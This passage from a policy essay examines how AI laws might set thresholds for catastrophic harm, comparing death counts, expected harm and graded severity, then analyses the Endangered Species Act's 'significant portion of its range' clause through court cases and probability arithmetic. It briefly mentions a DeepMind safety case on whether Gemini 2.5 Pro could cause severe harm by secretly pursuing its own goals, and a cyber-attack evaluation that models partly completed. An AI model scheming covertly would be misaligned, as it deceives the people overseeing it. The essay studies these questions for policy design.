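Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored that bill, plans his own, the Human Control Over AI Act, which he summarized for CNBC in September. Working from CNBC's report, Stan (2026) wrote in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations. It would also ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Khanna does not appear to have released the bill's text. Stan had not seen it, and in mid-November Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described the bill as planned.

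Khanna's drafters will have to decide how much of a population a model must destroy. International law offers a partial answer. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, defines crimes against humanity as certain acts committed in a widespread or systematic attack on "any civilian population". In the *Kunarac* case in 2002, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that such an attack need not reach the entire population of an area, as long as it targets a population rather than a few people at random. But the crime requires the accused to know about the attack. A company that carelessly releases a model that later kills a city's residents hasn't knowingly joined an attack on them, so Khanna's bill would need its own rule about intent.

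### Slow harm, surprises and gaming

Supporters of qualitative standards can point to at least three kinds of harm that a casualty count handles badly. Some harm is slow, like the loss of trust in elections. Some is spread so thinly that no victim loses much. And some will be unforeseen, because legislators can't list every way a new technology might go wrong.

However, numerical thresholds do not cause every gap in coverage. California's law would not cover the bank failures, even if they cost $50 billion, because they fall outside its list of covered conduct. Legislators could cover them by deleting the list and keeping the $1 billion threshold, without adding a standard about society as a whole. The argument for such a standard is strongest for harm that nobody can sensibly count, such as mass manipulation.

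Supporters can also argue that companies would find a qualitative standard harder to game than a numerical one. Suppose a developer estimates that a plausible attack using its model would kill or seriously injure 60 people. If it assumes that ambulances arrive slightly faster, the estimate falls to 45, which is below California's threshold. No such adjustment would make a "significant" impact insignificant. The company can still argue about what "significant" means, but a regulator can reject a bad argument about a word without having to show that a numerical estimate is wrong. This advantage depends on the regulator having enough staff and being willing to reject such arguments.

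### The vagueness objection

A regulator with that much freedom can also abuse it, and the people it regulates may not know what the law forbids. In the United States, courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. This void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the Constitution's guarantees of due process.

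How clear a law must be depends on the penalty. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a local ordinance that required a licence to sell items marketed for use with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, explaining that courts tolerate more imprecision in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. It said courts also tolerate more in business regulation, because companies can study the rules in advance and ask officials to clarify them. A duty to publish a plan for managing risks to "society as a whole" would probably survive a vagueness challenge, but a prison sentence based on the same words would be much harder to defend.

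The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has some of the heaviest penalties in any AI bill. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit their intellectual property. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike in a nuclear weapons case, though, a prosecutor would have no known example of a machine that can disempower humanity to show a jury.

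The closest precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal statute imposed longer sentences on people with previous convictions for violent felonies, including any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough. The Supreme Court struck the clause down because this required too much guesswork. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct.

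In a trial under the Sanders-Casar bill, the jury would have a real model and real test results, which the judges in *Johnson* lacked. But it would still have to imagine what disempowering humanity would take and whether this model could do it. The recklessness requirement helps a little, since prosecutors would normally have to prove that the defendant knew of the risk and ignored it. Even so, the disempowerment clause looks vulnerable to a vagueness challenge in all but extreme cases.

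The bill's rules on warning signs require more guesswork. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also bans systems with any "precursor" characteristic, one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six of them. (Crowell & Moring present several of these as the definition of superintelligence itself, which seems to be a mistake.) The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

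Other items on the list are clearer. For example, engineers can test whether a model can break into a secured computer. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can already do this and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies are developing now. This follows if the sponsors are right about what those systems can do. Defining the terms more precisely would remove the vagueness, but it would also show how much the bill bans.

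Undefined terms also cause problems in laws that don't carry prison sentences. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law in June 2026, and Khan (2026) annotated it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that the duty to evaluate models, the whistleblower protections and the liability rules all depend on "severe risk" or similar terms that OpenAI never defines precisely. As under California's whistleblower rules, an employee would have to guess whether the law protects her. OpenAI does propose to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so Congress could adopt their definition of catastrophic risk, but that would bring back thresholds based on deaths and dollar losses.

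### Leaving the detail to regulators

The usual reply is that a statute can state the principle and let regulators supply the detail. The EU did this with its Code of Practice. The Act also lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. In the United States, Congress can still expressly give such choices to an agency under *Loper Bright*. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court noted that the village could adopt regulations to narrow any vague terms in its ordinance.

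Khan cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act as a discouraging example. Congress passed it in 2022 to make companies in sectors such as energy and health care report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. The act left much of the definition of a reportable incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the duty to report does not begin until the agency finishes its rule. Khan says the definition was still not settled four years later. She expects similar fights over "critical safety incident" and "dangerous model behavior" in an AI law.

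Some of the delay comes from worthwhile safeguards. Khan points out that a US agency revising binding rules generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. This protects companies from sudden changes and makes it harder for them to rewrite the rules in private. The risk of companies doing so is real, because the government lacks methods for measuring several of the main risks, and OpenAI proposes that it develop them with the companies it will be measuring. Khan thinks whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI will define what counts as dangerous.

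The EU moved faster, publishing its Code less than a year after the Act entered into force and about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began. The EU also depended less on the extra guidance, because the Act already contained a working threshold for models and a list of serious incidents. Congress could similarly write a short list of covered harms that binds companies from the start, and let an agency add to it after public comment.

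## The case for expected harm and graded severity

Neither a list of covered harms nor a count of deaths specifies how likely a disaster must be before the law applies. Some researchers would build likelihood into the threshold by using expected harm, which is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its severity. Another option is to divide severity into levels, so that a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 60 million trigger different duties. With either approach, the law would no longer depend on a single cut-off.

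### Two models compared

Suppose one AI model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that terrorists kill 100,000 people with a biological weapon. A second model creates a 1-in-2 chance each year of an attack that kills 60. The first model's expected harm is 100 deaths a year (100,000 ÷ 1,000), and the second's is 30 (60 ÷ 2). A law based on expected harm would treat the first model as more than three times as dangerous, even though it would probably lead to no deaths in a century.

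California's definition doesn't rank the two models. Both disasters would kill more than 50 people, so both models pose a catastrophic risk if the risk is "foreseeable and material". A 1-in-2 chance is surely material, but a court might decide that a 1-in-1,000 chance isn't, and then the law would cover only the less dangerous model.

The count can also exclude a model with high expected harm because its likely attack falls just below the threshold. A third model with a 9-in-10 yearly chance of an attack that kills 45 people, and seriously injures nobody else, has an expected harm of about 40 deaths. That is higher than the second model's 30, but the third model falls outside the definition.

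A weakness of simple multiplication is that it treats 100,000 deaths in one attack as no worse than 100,000 separate deaths. Many people would disagree, since an attack on that scale would overwhelm hospitals and could bring down a government. Legislators could give larger disasters extra weight, but they would then have to justify the weight they chose.

### From expected harm to a threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, developed a method for setting thresholds this way. They wanted a common minimum for the leading AI companies, whose own thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them.

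The method starts with a scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For example, criminals might use ransomware against small businesses. Suppose that without AI, they make 10,000 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Multiplying these numbers gives a baseline harm of $500 million a year.

Analysts then estimate the same quantities assuming the criminals use AI. If a model lets them make 15,000 attempts and raises their success rate to 8 percent, the yearly harm becomes $1.2 billion, so the model adds $700 million. Newsom's expert group wanted legislators to concentrate on this added harm, called marginal risk. Analysts repeat the calculation for each scenario and add up the results.

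They also adjust for how the company releases the model, with public access as the baseline. Limiting access to vetted customers should reduce harm, while publishing the model's weights can increase it, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Nobody can observe most of these quantities for a new model, so the method needs an indicator, a test result that stands in for the danger. A good indicator bears directly on the risk, can be replicated by outsiders, and has a top score that current models haven't reached. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues chose a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but in results from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

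The last step is to set the threshold at which a company would have to strengthen its safeguards. A model would cross it by completing the whole attack at all within a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because models succeed more often with more computing power. This threshold would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's existing cyber threshold, but Anthropic had none for Mythos Preview, the better performer on the test.

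To guard against lucky results, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But under the proposed formula, a single lucky success would still meet this requirement. Requiring several successes would fix this.

One paper estimates that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. To bring that below $1 billion, the company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release gives them. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, where, as the paper acknowledges, it applies to a single incident rather than a yearly total. About 73 percent of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, most of them small. An expected-harm law would count these losses, which California's single-incident rule leaves out.

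### How severe is severe?

A law can also grade severity without multiplying it by probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes scales that start with levels such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths and extend to 10 million. A legislature could require a report at a low level, an outside audit at a higher one, and a shutdown near the top.

Google DeepMind's experience shows why someone has to define the levels of severity. The company published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, claiming that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the document never defined severe harm. DeepMind had written elsewhere that the question "is the purview of society". The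 reviewers answered that, until society agrees, the company must still state the scale of harm its argument covers. They defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

Other definitions start much higher. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sets its "catastrophic" level at more than one million deaths. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses six levels, which begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Researchers who study global catastrophes often define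 one as the death of 10 percent of humanity, now about 830 million people.

| Definition or level | Deaths at which it begins | Multiple of California's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" (also counts serious injuries) | More than 50 | 1 |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, "severe harm" | 100 | 2 |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" (also counts grave injuries) | Thousands | At least 40 |
| Expert study, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million | 20,000 |
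| Six-level scale, "globally catastrophic" | 500 million | 10 million |
| Death of 10 percent of humanity | About 830 million | About 17 million |

The highest definition's threshold is therefore roughly ten million times California's. On the six-level scale, a disaster that kills 51 people is only at level 2, "tragic", where the examples include a plane crash. Calling a harm "catastrophic" thus does little to establish where a legal threshold should be. California's count isn't necessarily too low, because a duty to publish a safety plan should begin well below the disasters that legislators fear most.

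Graded scales have arbitrary cut-offs too. Wisakanto and colleagues set theirs by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on) and rounding the results. They picked the starting point because it produced levels of a practical size. Their scale has more arbitrary cut-offs than a single threshold does, but each one matters less if the consequences increase gradually from level to level.

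A percentage of humanity is a poor choice for the only threshold in a law. Every American could die and the disaster would still fall short of a 10 percent threshold. The number of deaths required also rises as the population grows. In 1950, about 250 million would have been enough. A percentage makes more sense as the top level of a scale whose lower levels cover smaller disasters.

Severity scales can also include harm that nobody can count. The top level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers global democratic collapse and total surveillance as well as deaths. Officials could rate a model that slowly destroyed trust in elections on such a scale, but they would have to choose the level from a written description, which brings back some of the vagueness of the EU's approach.

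### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

Critics of expected harm say the probabilities are too uncertain to base enforcement on. A company facing a shutdown order would hire experts to testify that the chance of a biological attack was 1 in 100,000, not 1 in 1,000. In the example above, this would cut the estimate of expected harm from 100 deaths a year to one. A judge would have no history of similar attacks to check either figure against.

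Critics of the method can find plenty of evidence in its supporters' own work. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They estimate worldwide losses from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and their figures for how well restricted access works are their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that none expressed the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity.

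One reply is that regulators don't need exact probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt a method engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. In their version, assessors place each probability in a tenfold band, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and combine the band with the severity level to get a risk level from 0 to 9. The 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths gets a 6, and the 1-in-2 chance of 60 deaths gets a 5.

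Bands help with small disagreements, but not with the hundredfold one between the company's experts and the government's. They also create disputes about borders. A chance of 1 in 1,000 falls exactly on a border, and if it were slightly lower, the two models would tie at 5. Bands also hide large differences within a single cell of the table. The cell for a level 4 disaster with a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 covers expected harm from 4 deaths to about 3,500. Nuclear engineers can combine the known failure rates of separate parts, but as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, modern AI systems don't divide as neatly into parts.

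A better reply from supporters is that fixed counts don't avoid the problem. A developer in California must already decide whether a risk of 51 deaths is "foreseeable and material", which requires some view of the probability. An expected-harm law would make the developer state that view, so that others could challenge it.

Some conclusions also stay the same when the estimates change. At the lowest figure for cybercrime losses, the added harm from public release would be about $14 billion a year. If defensive AI cancelled out all the phishing and other common attacks, about $18 billion of the original $68 billion would remain. Both figures are far above $1 billion. But both checks keep the same assumptions about how much AI increases attacks, and those are guesses too.

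Expected harm therefore seems more useful for choosing a threshold than for enforcing one. Regulators could use rough estimates to decide which capabilities deserve attention, then write a rule about test results that a court can verify. Anterola and colleagues take a similar position. They say their cyber threshold would still apply if the dollar figures changed, because a model that can complete the whole attack is different in kind from one that can't. They also call it "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no regulator can yet penalise a company for missing a standard that all companies share.

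### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that copies California's count, would also write a form of expected harm into law. Independent reviewers would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the U.S. House version, this means safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

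Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. The bill doesn't set a dollar value per death, but at $10 million each, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the model passes easily. Now suppose the model might also kill everyone on Earth. At the same value per death, a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.7 million would cancel out the $50 billion. The reviewer's answer could then depend on whether the chance is 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100 million, which nobody can reliably tell apart.

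Under the bill, harm also is weighed against a model's benefits only if it fits the definition of catastrophic risk, but the benefits have no such limit. The comparison therefore leaves out a likely attack that would kill 40 people, but can include every hour that the model saves an office worker.

A very useful model could also pass the test without cheap precautions. In the example, a $5 million safeguard that halved the risk of the biological attack would prevent $500 million in expected harm each year. But the test, read literally, doesn't require the safeguard, because the benefits outweigh the risk without it. Drafters could fix this by requiring every safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs.

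A developer that fails the test faces fairly mild consequences at first. The reviewer recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The fines in this part of the bill cover offences such as denying the reviewer access or misleading the government, but not the failure itself. The reviewer risks a heavier penalty, because the government must be able to revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

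If the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the reviewer must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. To suspend a model, the Secretary must make a finding about that risk alone, without weighing the model's benefits. A model could therefore pass the reviewer's test because of its benefits and still face suspension.

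## The view that a portion counts only if the whole depends on it

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 covers harm to the whole and harm to a part in a single phrase. A species is endangered if it is in danger of extinction "throughout all or a ...". The same phrase appears in the definition of a threatened species, which is one likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. Congress did not define "significant" or "range".

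The US Fish and Wildlife Service applies the Act to land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service applies it to marine ones. The two agencies, known as the Services, have twice defended a dependence reading, on which a portion is significant only if its loss would endanger the whole species. They had good practical reasons, but federal courts rejected both versions because they made the partial-harm clause redundant. Simple arithmetic suggests that the judges were right about the earlier version but went slightly too far in rejecting the later one.

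### What follows from listing

The Services must base their decision on whether to list a species only on scientific and commercial data about its condition. They look for lost habitat, overhunting or other overuse, disease or predation, weak legal protection, and any other threat to the species' survival.

Once a species is listed, federal agencies must consult the Services to ensure that nothing they carry out, fund or authorise is likely to jeopardise the species or destroy its critical habitat, as Judkins explains in *Deciphering the ESA's Enigmatic SPR Phrase*, an article for Lewis & Clark Law School. A pipeline that needs a federal permit can therefore be delayed or changed because of a listed toad. The Act also generally bans killing or harming endangered animals, and the Services can extend its full protections to threatened species.

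These protections apply to every member of the species, wherever it lives. Suppose a frog is dying out in Oregon but thriving in Montana. If Oregon is a significant portion of the frog's range, the Services must list it in both states, and a builder in Montana has to avoid harming the frogs there.

The Interior Department tried to avoid this result in 2007, when its chief lawyer concluded that the government could limit protection to the portion where a species was in danger. But in 2010 two district courts, in cases about gray wolves and prairie dogs, held that the Act does not allow the government to list part of a species in this way. The smallest unit it can list is a subspecies or a "distinct population segment", meaning a separate and important population of a vertebrate. The department withdrew its opinion in 2011. An appeals court later vacated the wolf decision because action by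 Congress had made the appeal moot, but the Services still found the decision's reasoning persuasive.

After that, every portion they called significant could lead to protection for the entire species, so they had a strong incentive to define the word narrowly.

### The 2014 definition

The Services published a draft policy in 2011 and received about 42,000 comments, nearly all of them form letters. They then adopted a binding version, the Federal Register's *Final Policy on Interpretation of the Phrase "Significant Portion of Its Range"* (2014).

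Under this policy, the Services first ask whether the species is endangered or threatened throughout all of its range. If it is, they list it without considering portions. If it isn't, they look for a significant portion, meaning one that contributes so much to the species' viability that the whole species would be endangered or threatened without the members living there. If the species is endangered or threatened within that portion, they list the whole species.

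The Services gave an example of a species with two main populations. One lives in Portion Y, where it faces only moderate threats, but the area is so small or uniform that a single chance disaster could wipe it out. The other lives in Portion X and faces severe threats. While both populations survive, the species is reasonably safe, because one disaster is unlikely to hit both and the survivors can help the damaged population recover. Portion X is significant because, if its population died out, the species would depend entirely on Portion Y and would be in danger of extinction.

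Some commenters wanted the Services to count size instead, such as the percentage of the range at risk. The Services replied that size is only one part of a portion's biological importance. For example, a small marsh might produce most of a duck's young, while a huge stretch of its range supports only a few birds. They chose to ask how losing the portion would affect three qualities:

- resiliency, or whether the remaining populations could withstand bad years
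- redundancy, or whether enough separate populations would remain to survive a catastrophe
- representation, or whether the species would keep enough variety to adapt to change

The Kalispel Tribe of Indians suggested that a portion could also be significant for its cultural, historical or educational value. The Services declined, because the Act's protections focus on species and their survival. They conceded that judgements about biological importance are "necessarily subjective to some degree". Idaho's wildlife department pointed out that officials could divide a range in a vast number of ways. The Services answered that they would study only portions that might be both significant and at risk, usually those where threats are concentrated.

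The policy set a high threshold because, under its rules, listing covers the whole species. Nearly every portion contributes something to a species' survival. If any contribution were enough, a minor local decline could bring restrictions across the country and divert money from species much closer to extinction. Florida's wildlife commission worried that the government would list species that were "thriving and well managed" in part of their range. The Services thought this unlikely under their definition. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's press release *Federal Wildlife Agencies Finalize Policy to Improve Implementation of Endangered Species Act* predicted that significant portions would rarely decide a case.

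The concern about cost is reasonable, but it applies less to vertebrates. Under the policy, the Services were to list only the animals in a significant portion if those animals also formed a distinct population segment. This rule could apply to an isolated group of wolves but not to plants or insects, because Congress limited population listings to vertebrates in 1978. The Services also expected few significant portions to match a distinct population segment.

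### When danger to a portion endangers the whole

Whether the partial-harm clause adds anything under the 2014 definition depends on how risk to the portion affects risk to the whole. Suppose "danger" means at least a 20 percent chance of loss over some fixed period. The Act sets no such percentage, so this figure and the ones below are only illustrative.

Suppose the population in Portion X has a 30 percent chance of dying out. If it does, the species has a 50 percent chance of extinction. If it survives, the species' chance of extinction is only 2 percent. The risk to the whole species is then:

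(0.30 × 0.50) + (0.70 × 0.02) = 0.164, or 16.4 percent.

Portion X is in danger because its 30 percent risk is above the threshold. It is also significant because its loss would raise the species' risk to 50 percent. But the species as a whole is not in danger at 16.4 percent, so only the partial-harm clause protects it.

If the portion's chance of loss rises to 60 percent, the risk to the whole becomes (0.60 × 0.50) + (0.40 × 0.02), or 30.8 percent. The species already qualifies under the whole-system clause, so the partial-harm clause adds nothing.

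In general, let *t* be the threshold for danger and *p* the chance that the portion is lost. Let *a* be the species' chance of extinction if the portion is lost, and *b* its chance if the portion survives. The risk to the whole is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The partial-harm clause adds something only when *p* and *a* are both at least *t* but the risk to the whole is below *t*. If *a* is larger than *b*, the last condition requires *p* to be below (*t* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*). In the example, the limit is 0.18 ÷ 0.48, or 37.5 percent.

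The next table keeps the threshold at 20 percent and the risk if the portion survives at 2 percent, but varies how much the species depends on the portion.

| Species' chance of extinction if the portion is lost | Portion's chance of loss for which only the partial-harm clause applies |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | From 20 to just under 100 percent |
| 30 percent | From 20 to about 64 percent |
| 50 percent | From 20 to just under 37.5 percent |
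| 90 percent | From 20 to about 20.5 percent |

The clause adds less the more the species depends on the portion. If losing the portion made extinction certain, the clause would add nothing, because the whole would be in at least as much danger as the portion.

In the five-region electricity grid, danger to the northern region also does not always mean danger to the whole grid, even if the north counts as significant only because the whole grid depends on it. With the figures above, an AI model could create a 30 percent chance of a collapse in the north and a 16.4 percent chance of a national one. If the other figures stayed the same, the partial-harm clause would become redundant once the chance of a northern collapse reached 37.5 percent, or once the chance of that collapse spreading nationwide reached 62 percent.

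The Act's "threatened" category further limits when the clause matters. If the portion in the first row of the table has a 90 percent chance of loss, the species' risk of extinction is 18.2 percent, so it isn't endangered as a whole. But losing the portion would raise that risk to 20 percent and make the species endangered. If "likely" means more likely than not, and the loss would come within the foreseeable future, the species already qualifies as threatened throughout its range. The clause therefore stops mattering in every row of the table once the portion's loss is more likely than not. This objection doesn't apply to the example with a 30 percent chance of loss, because that species isn't likely to become endangered.

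The Services' draft counted a portion only if its loss would leave the species endangered. The final policy also counted a portion whose loss would leave the species threatened. This change helps a little by giving the partial-harm clause some additional cases to cover, since a species can be likely to become threatened without yet being threatened.

### The horned lizard

In 2001 a court rejected the earlier version of the dependence reading in a case about the flat-tailed horned lizard, which lives in the deserts of California, Arizona and northwestern Mexico. Farms, cities and the filling of the Salton Sea had taken about 34 percent of its historical range. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list it as threatened in 1993 but withdrew the proposal in 1997, shortly after several agencies signed a voluntary conservation agreement. The government did not dispute that the lizard might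 face threats on private land, but argued that public land held enough habitat to sustain the species.

Defenders of Wildlife and other conservation groups sued, arguing that the private land could itself be a significant portion of the lizard's range. The government's lawyers responded that a species qualifies only when threats in "enough key portions of its range" put the entire species at risk of extinction.

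Judge Marsha Berzon rejected this reading in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Norton* (2001), writing for the federal appeals court that covers the western states. She admitted that the statutory phrase was puzzling, since "extinction" normally means that no member of a species survives anywhere. But if danger in a significant portion always means danger to the entire species, the words "all" and "a significant portion" have the same effect. The government's lawyers replied that the phrase allowed protection before a species reached the brink of extinction. Berzon answered that Congress had already provided for this with the category of threatened species.

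The arithmetic supports her. The government's test required the whole species to be in danger before a portion could count, so any case that meets this test also meets the whole-system clause, whatever the probabilities. The 2014 policy is different because it depends on what would happen if the portion were gone, not on whether the danger there already puts the whole species in danger.

Berzon also rejected the conservation groups' alternative, which relied on a projected loss of 82 percent of the lizard's habitat. A species with a very large range might lose most of it and stay healthy, while a species with a tiny range might be in trouble after losing a small part. The groups cited another lizard, which the government had listed with half of its historical habitat remaining. Berzon thought such examples only showed that the right percentage varied from case to case. She added that Congress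 could have written a percentage into the Act. Without a fixed figure, she thought, the groups' test began to resemble the government's, because the loss it required seemed to be whatever amount would make total extinction likely.

She therefore rejected a test based on a percentage alone, but she did not require that the whole species depend on the portion. She held that a species could qualify if there were "major geographical areas in which it is no longer viable but once was". The court found the withdrawal arbitrary and told the government to reconsider.

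The conservation groups won the argument about the phrase, but the lizard was still not listed. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reviewed the lost habitat and decided that it was not a significant portion of the range. In 2011 the Service again withdrew its 1993 listing proposal because it had concluded that the threats were less serious than it once believed. Berzon's ruling had a larger effect on policy, and the Department of the Interior acknowledged in its 2007 opinion that the ruling was part of the reason it needed a new interpretation.

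Some lawyers think the government's first interpretation was right. *A Common-Sense Interpretation*, a paper from the Phoenix law firm Fennemore Craig on the statutory phrase, treats "all" and "a significant portion" as complementary parts of one test. On this view, a species qualifies if it faces extinction in enough of its range to threaten the species as a whole, even if it remains common in some places.

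This defence works best if "in danger throughout all of its range" means in danger in every place the species lives. Berzon read it to mean that the species as a whole might die out. On the first reading, "a significant portion" adds something, because it covers a species that is safe in a few valleys but losing too much elsewhere to survive. However, "all" then becomes redundant, since a species in danger everywhere is also in danger in enough places to meet the "significant portion" test. A court could treat "all" as emphasis, but it would still have to explain why it accepted one redundancy to avoid another.

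### The pygmy owl and the sage grouse

A court struck down the 2014 policy less than three years after it took effect. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, had challenged both the policy and the Fish and Wildlife Service's 2011 decision not to protect a pygmy owl found in Arizona. *Center for Biological Diversity v. Jewell*, a case note on the 2017 decision, describes the policy as protecting a species only when it was at risk throughout its range. Judge Rosemary Márquez concluded that the Services' definition had this effect, although they hadn't written it that way.

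Márquez set out three conditions for listing a species because of a significant portion. The species as a whole must not be endangered or threatened, it must become endangered or threatened if the portion is lost, and it must already be endangered or threatened in that portion. She thought no species could meet all three, because if a portion is vital to a species and the species is in danger there, the whole species must be in danger too.

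The government offered the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, as a counterexample, because it had used the partial-harm clause to list a population off Tanzania. Márquez found that the government had applied a lower standard than its own policy set. It had asked whether losing the portion would significantly increase the risk of extinction, not whether the loss would leave the fish endangered or threatened, as the policy required. She held the decision on the owl invalid and vacated the policy, but later limited the order on the policy to Arizona.

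The next case concerned the bi-state sage grouse, a distinct population of roughly 2,500 to 9,800 birds on the border of California and Nevada. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed in 2013 to list it as threatened but withdrew the proposal in 2015, relying partly on conservation work that agencies and landowners had planned. The Service also considered the three areas where the birds seemed most vulnerable and found that they were not threatened there.

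In May 2018 Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero ruled against the government. He found too little evidence that the population was stable or that the conservation work would succeed, which was enough to undo the withdrawal. He also adopted Márquez's reasoning about the policy. He found the Services' two-population example unpersuasive because they hadn't adequately explained how the whole species could be safe while Portion X faced severe threats.

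The government's real example was the giant manta ray, whose numbers were falling in the Indo-Pacific and eastern Pacific. Officials had too little information about the Atlantic to judge the risk to the whole species. Spero replied that officials had never found the whole species to be safe, so the manta ray did not show that all three conditions could hold at once. He thought better data would probably have shown that the whole species was at risk.

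In August, Spero issued a remedy order in the Northern District of California, *Desert Survivors, et al v. US Department of the Interior* (2018). He cancelled the withdrawal of the proposal to list the grouse, restored the proposal, and required a new decision. The government asked him to vacate the definition of "significant" only in Nevada and eastern California, where the grouse lives. He refused and vacated it without geographic limit, partly because some other species live both inside and outside that area and would have come under two definitions. His order left other parts of the policy in place, although a court in Washington struck down a related part in 2020.

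According to ELR's case summary *Desert Survivors v. United States Department of the Interior* (2022), the Fish and Wildlife Service withdrew the grouse proposal again in 2020, and a judge vacated that withdrawal in May 2022.

### Where the judges went too far

Márquez's reasoning treats a species that might come to be in danger as one that already is. In the example with a 30 percent risk to the portion, the portion is in danger, and the species would be in danger without it. But the species' present risk is only 16.4 percent, because the portion has a 70 percent chance of surviving. All three of her conditions hold, at least if "likely" means more likely than not and the chance of later decline is also low enough. Spero went further in the remedy order, claiming that the policy "cannot be reconciled with any set of facts". That claim is too strong, because one consistent set of numbers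 is enough to disprove it.

The Services didn't make the point clearly, though, because their example described the threats to Portion X as severe without estimating the chance of loss. If that chance was 60 percent, the judges were right about the example. The manta ray example was stronger than Spero allowed, because the clause gave officials grounds to protect a species when they understood the danger in two oceans but not in a third. But the problem there was missing evidence about the whole species, and the policy's definition of "significant" did not mention missing evidence.

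The judges' argument from congressional intent was better than the claim that no such case could exist. In *Norton*, Berzon quoted a 1973 House report that called the inclusion of species endangered in only a portion of their range "a significant shift" from earlier law. Congress probably did not intend that shift to help only species whose vital portions had a 20 to 37.5 percent chance of loss. Biologists would also struggle to tell a 30 percent chance, at which the clause would be decisive, from a 40 percent chance, at which it would be redundant.

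## The view that a portion counts in its own right

On the independent reading, the Services can call a portion of a species' range significant even if the species would survive without it. For example, the Rocky Mountains could be a significant portion of the wolf's range even if wolves in Alaska might be safe for centuries while those in the Rockies die out. The partial-harm clause therefore covers many cases, as the judges in *Norton*, *Jewell* and *Desert Survivors* thought it should.

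Doan (2020), in *Significant Portion of Its Range*, an article on how to interpret the phrase, reports that one amendment proposed in Congress in 1978 would have replaced "significant" with "essential", which is close to the dependence reading. Another would have deleted "significant", so that any portion would qualify. Neither became law. Courts give failed amendments little weight, but the failure of these two suggests that Congress wanted something between them.

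Under the independent reading, officials must still determine how large or important a portion has to be to count, and whether a species in danger there is protected only in that portion or everywhere.

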